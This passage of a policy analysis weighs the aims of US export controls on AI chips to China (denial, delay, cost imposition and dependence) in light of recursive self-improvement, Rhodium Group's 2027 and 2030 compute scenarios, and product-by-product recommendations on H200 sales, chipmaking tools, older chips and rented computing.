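The thresholds are matters of judgment, but it is important to set them before the results come in. Missing one does not always mean that officials should lift the controls. If Chinese models' lag shrinks because of smuggling, stricter enforcement may be the sensible response, but it will do much less if the lag shrinks because Huawei's chips have become good.

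By these conditions, denial has probably failed, and the case for dependence looks weak. According to EconoTimes' *Emily Harding says US chip exports to China need closer scrutiny* (2026), Harding, of CSIS, said in November that some policymakers felt misled by the argument that selling chips to China would hold back its industry. Beijing did much to undermine that argument by refusing most of the chips Washington had approved. Delay is harder to judge. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, reports that Chinese models may fall up to nine months behind, but attributes this to a crackdown on distillation and the immaturity of Chinese chips as well as to export controls.

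### If AI improves itself

The value of a delay depends on how AI develops. AI companies already use their models to write code and run experiments for the next generation. This process is called recursive self-improvement, and in its full form models would build their successors without human help. Rhodium Group thinks the full form is not yet possible but may be near. It sees the dispute over controls as a disagreement about whether full self-improvement would give the leader a decisive advantage or have effects spread over many years.

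Suppose a Chinese lab is one year behind an American one. If AI capability rises by one unit a year, the Chinese lab is always one unit behind. If AI speeds up its own development so that capability doubles every year, the two labs might be at 2 units and 1 unit after one year, and at 32 and 16 after five. The delay is still a year, but the capability gap has grown from 1 unit to 16. If the leader could use that gap to secure a lasting military or economic advantage, a year's delay would be worth more than any of the cost estimates.

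The delay itself would grow only if the leader could also move faster than the follower did at the same stage. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) argues that it could, because more chips let a lab run more experiments and find better methods, which get more out of every chip, and this cycle speeds up as models take over more of the research. Anthropic thinks the United States could lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028 if it tightened controls and stopped distillation, but that the chance may not last. The company, which is American and develops the Claude models, competes with Chinese labs, so it stands to gain from the policy it recommends.

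Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also wants the lead so that the United States can slow AI development. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) says AI has advanced drastically faster since about the summer of 2026, mainly because AI now helps to build AI. Amodei argues that even an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger. The United States can take that time more safely if China cannot use it to catch up. The sequel, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), restates his plan for Washington to coordinate with China on safety while "holding the line on export controls", and proposes speed limits to prevent full self-improvement.

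Some evidence suggests that the acceleration is real. CFR's *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* reports that in the second quarter of 2026 a typical Anthropic engineer produced eight times as much code a day as two years earlier, and that AI wrote 80% of the company's code. But these figures measure coding, and faster coding does not by itself give one country a lasting lead.

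The weaker part of the argument is the step from a faster laboratory to a lasting national advantage. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) asks what exactly the United States would lead in, by how much and for how long, and how a better model would lead to military domination. He also asks why manufacturing, energy and alliances would stop mattering, and adds that if AI became powerful enough to make them irrelevant, it is not obvious that the United States would still control it. Goujon and colleagues call the belief that Washington can "lock in" its lead hubris.

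If Bauschard is right, the contest could last for decades, and factories and engineers would matter more than a one-year lead in models. The controls would then seriously hurt the United States if they pushed money into a Chinese chip industry that later paid for itself. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, takes something like this view. According to Rhodium Group, he treats self-improvement as another step in AI's normal development and argues that tighter controls would only speed up China's path to self-reliance.

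### Two policies and two dates

Rhodium Group's two scenarios for American policy show the effect of timing. In the looser one, which it calls transactional, President Trump bargains with Beijing, and Chinese companies keep renting chips through American cloud providers. In the strict one, Washington withdraws the H200 licences and closes off smuggling and unregulated rental.

The American advantage in computing peaks at 7 times in 2027 under the transactional policy, while strict enforcement doubles it from 6 to 12 times that year. The table turns these multiples, and Rhodium Group's multiples for 2030, into the computing available to Chinese companies, rented chips included, for every 100 units in the United States:

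| American policy | 2027 | 2030, if Chinese chip production grows slowly | 2030, if it grows quickly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transactional | 14 | 20 | 33 |
| Strict | 8 | 6 | 20 |

If strict enforcement causes the fast growth, as critics expect, China has 20 units in 2030 under either policy. But in 2027 it has 8 under the strict policy and 14 under the transactional one. If the decisive period for AI comes in 2027 or 2028, strict enforcement is better even on the critics' assumption. If it comes after 2030, strict enforcement has gained a temporary lead and helped create a stronger Chinese chip industry. Some of China's 20 units under the transactional policy would be rented, and American providers could cut them off.

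The comparison rests on a few multiples derived from forecasts of Chinese production, which is the hardest part of the subject to predict. Rhodium Group also doubts that Washington will carry out either policy in full. It thinks a muddled path between them is more likely, because the administration fears Chinese retaliation and its advisers keep gaining and losing influence. It thinks neither policy can be coherent unless Washington first closes off smuggling and unregulated rental.

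### What each aim recommends

The aims disagree most sharply about particular products.

| | If the aim is denial | If the aim is delay | If the aim is cost imposition | If the aim is dependence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H200 sales | Refuse | Refuse until Huawei can make similar chips in quantity | Refuse while Nvidia can sell the chips elsewhere | Sell |
| Chipmaking tools | Ban advanced tools and servicing across China | The same, with allies, before China stockpiles more | Withhold only tools that China cannot soon make | Sell and keep servicing them |
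| Older chips | Leave open, since they are too common to withhold | Leave open | Sell freely, so that Chinese factories have fewer customers | Sell, and limit purchases from China |
| Rented computing | Ban it everywhere, including in the United States | Ban large clusters | Ban it or make it expensive | Allow it through American providers |

Huang's case for selling the H200 is the dependence argument. The Institute for Progress (IFP 2026), a Washington think tank, estimated in March that the January rule could allow exports of up to a million chips, giving Chinese labs about four times as much computing as China could manufacture that year. In separate work on the B30A, a proposed Nvidia chip for China, IFP argues that American sales would not take customers from Huawei, because Huawei cannot make enough chips to meet demand. This is a good answer for the next year or two, but it applies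 less to the longer run, when Huawei may expand its factories and the habits of Chinese developers matter more.

Dependence also requires a steady supplier. Esposito and Sergi point out that Washington has reversed itself several times on the H20 alone, and that each reversal gives Chinese companies another reason to buy at home. A policy of keeping China dependent on American chips can hardly work if Chinese buyers expect to lose access under the next administration, or even next month.

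Supporters of denial and supporters of delay agree most about chipmaking tools. Chhabra (2025), testifying to senators for Anthropic, called access to advanced chips and the tools to make them the most significant factor the United States can control. Anthropic wants to close the gaps that still let China buy and service deep ultraviolet machines. The MATCH Act would do much of this by replacing controls on particular companies with a ban covering all of China. Dutch sales of advanced lithography machines to China doubled in 2023 and doubled again in 2024, so a ban now would come after China has already done much of its buying.

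The strategy would also need the allies. Emily Kilcrease of CNAS argued in 2023 that multilateral cooperation was vital to it. In *Choking on Export Controls?* (2025), Kilcrease called the agreement with Japan and the Netherlands a political success but only "a single tactical victory". Neither country matched every American control, and neither barred its citizens from working in advanced Chinese factories.

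Judging controls by cost would exempt some chipmaking tools. Chinese etching and deposition machines are already nearly good enough, so banning foreign ones mostly gives Chinese toolmakers more customers. Wessner (2026), in *Rethinking Export Controls as a Tool in Modern Technology Competition*, also favors selective controls, but for a different reason. He thinks controls can delay China but cannot secure lasting American leadership, so he would pair targeted restrictions with sustained investment in American innovation. His approach holds up reasonably well however AI develops, since the restrictions help if the next few years are decisive and the investment helps if they are not.

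Export controls are mostly the wrong tool for older chips. ChinaFile's *New Export Controls on Chinese Semiconductors May Prove Self-Defeating* (2022) warned, three weeks before the October rules, that limits on older chipmaking equipment would hurt American companies without much damage to Chinese innovation. The present worry is that the world will come to depend on China for older chips. Rhodium Group's *Thin Ice* (2024) groups the arguments for American action into unfair competition, the replacement of foreign suppliers in the Chinese market, cybersecurity, and the leverage China could gain over countries that need its chips. The Nexperia shortage showed how that leverage works. Tariffs and purchasing rules can reduce that leverage, whereas refusing to sell older chips to China would give Chinese factories more customers.

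People who agree that China should get fewer chips disagree about whether Chinese companies should be able to rent computing power. Scissors and Wong (2026), in *The Nvidia Fiasco Is an Opportunity for Congress* (American Enterprise Institute), want Congress to close the remaining loopholes. The House had already passed the Remote Access Security Act 369 to 22 in January 2026. But renting has the advantage that a provider can cut off access the day Washington tells it to, while a chip sold to a Chinese company stays in China for years.

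Cluster size matters too. Harithas estimates that the United States had about 14.3 million AI accelerators at the end of 2025 and China 4.6 million, but he thinks these totals matter less than whether China can gather enough chips for one lab to keep up. The largest American training clusters had about 100,000 chips when he wrote. The November 2026 rule sets its threshold at about 760 H200s, which is low enough to suit an aim of denial. If the aim is delay, officials could set it much higher, let American providers keep their smaller Chinese customers, and assign their limited inspectors to the few sites large enough to train a leading model.
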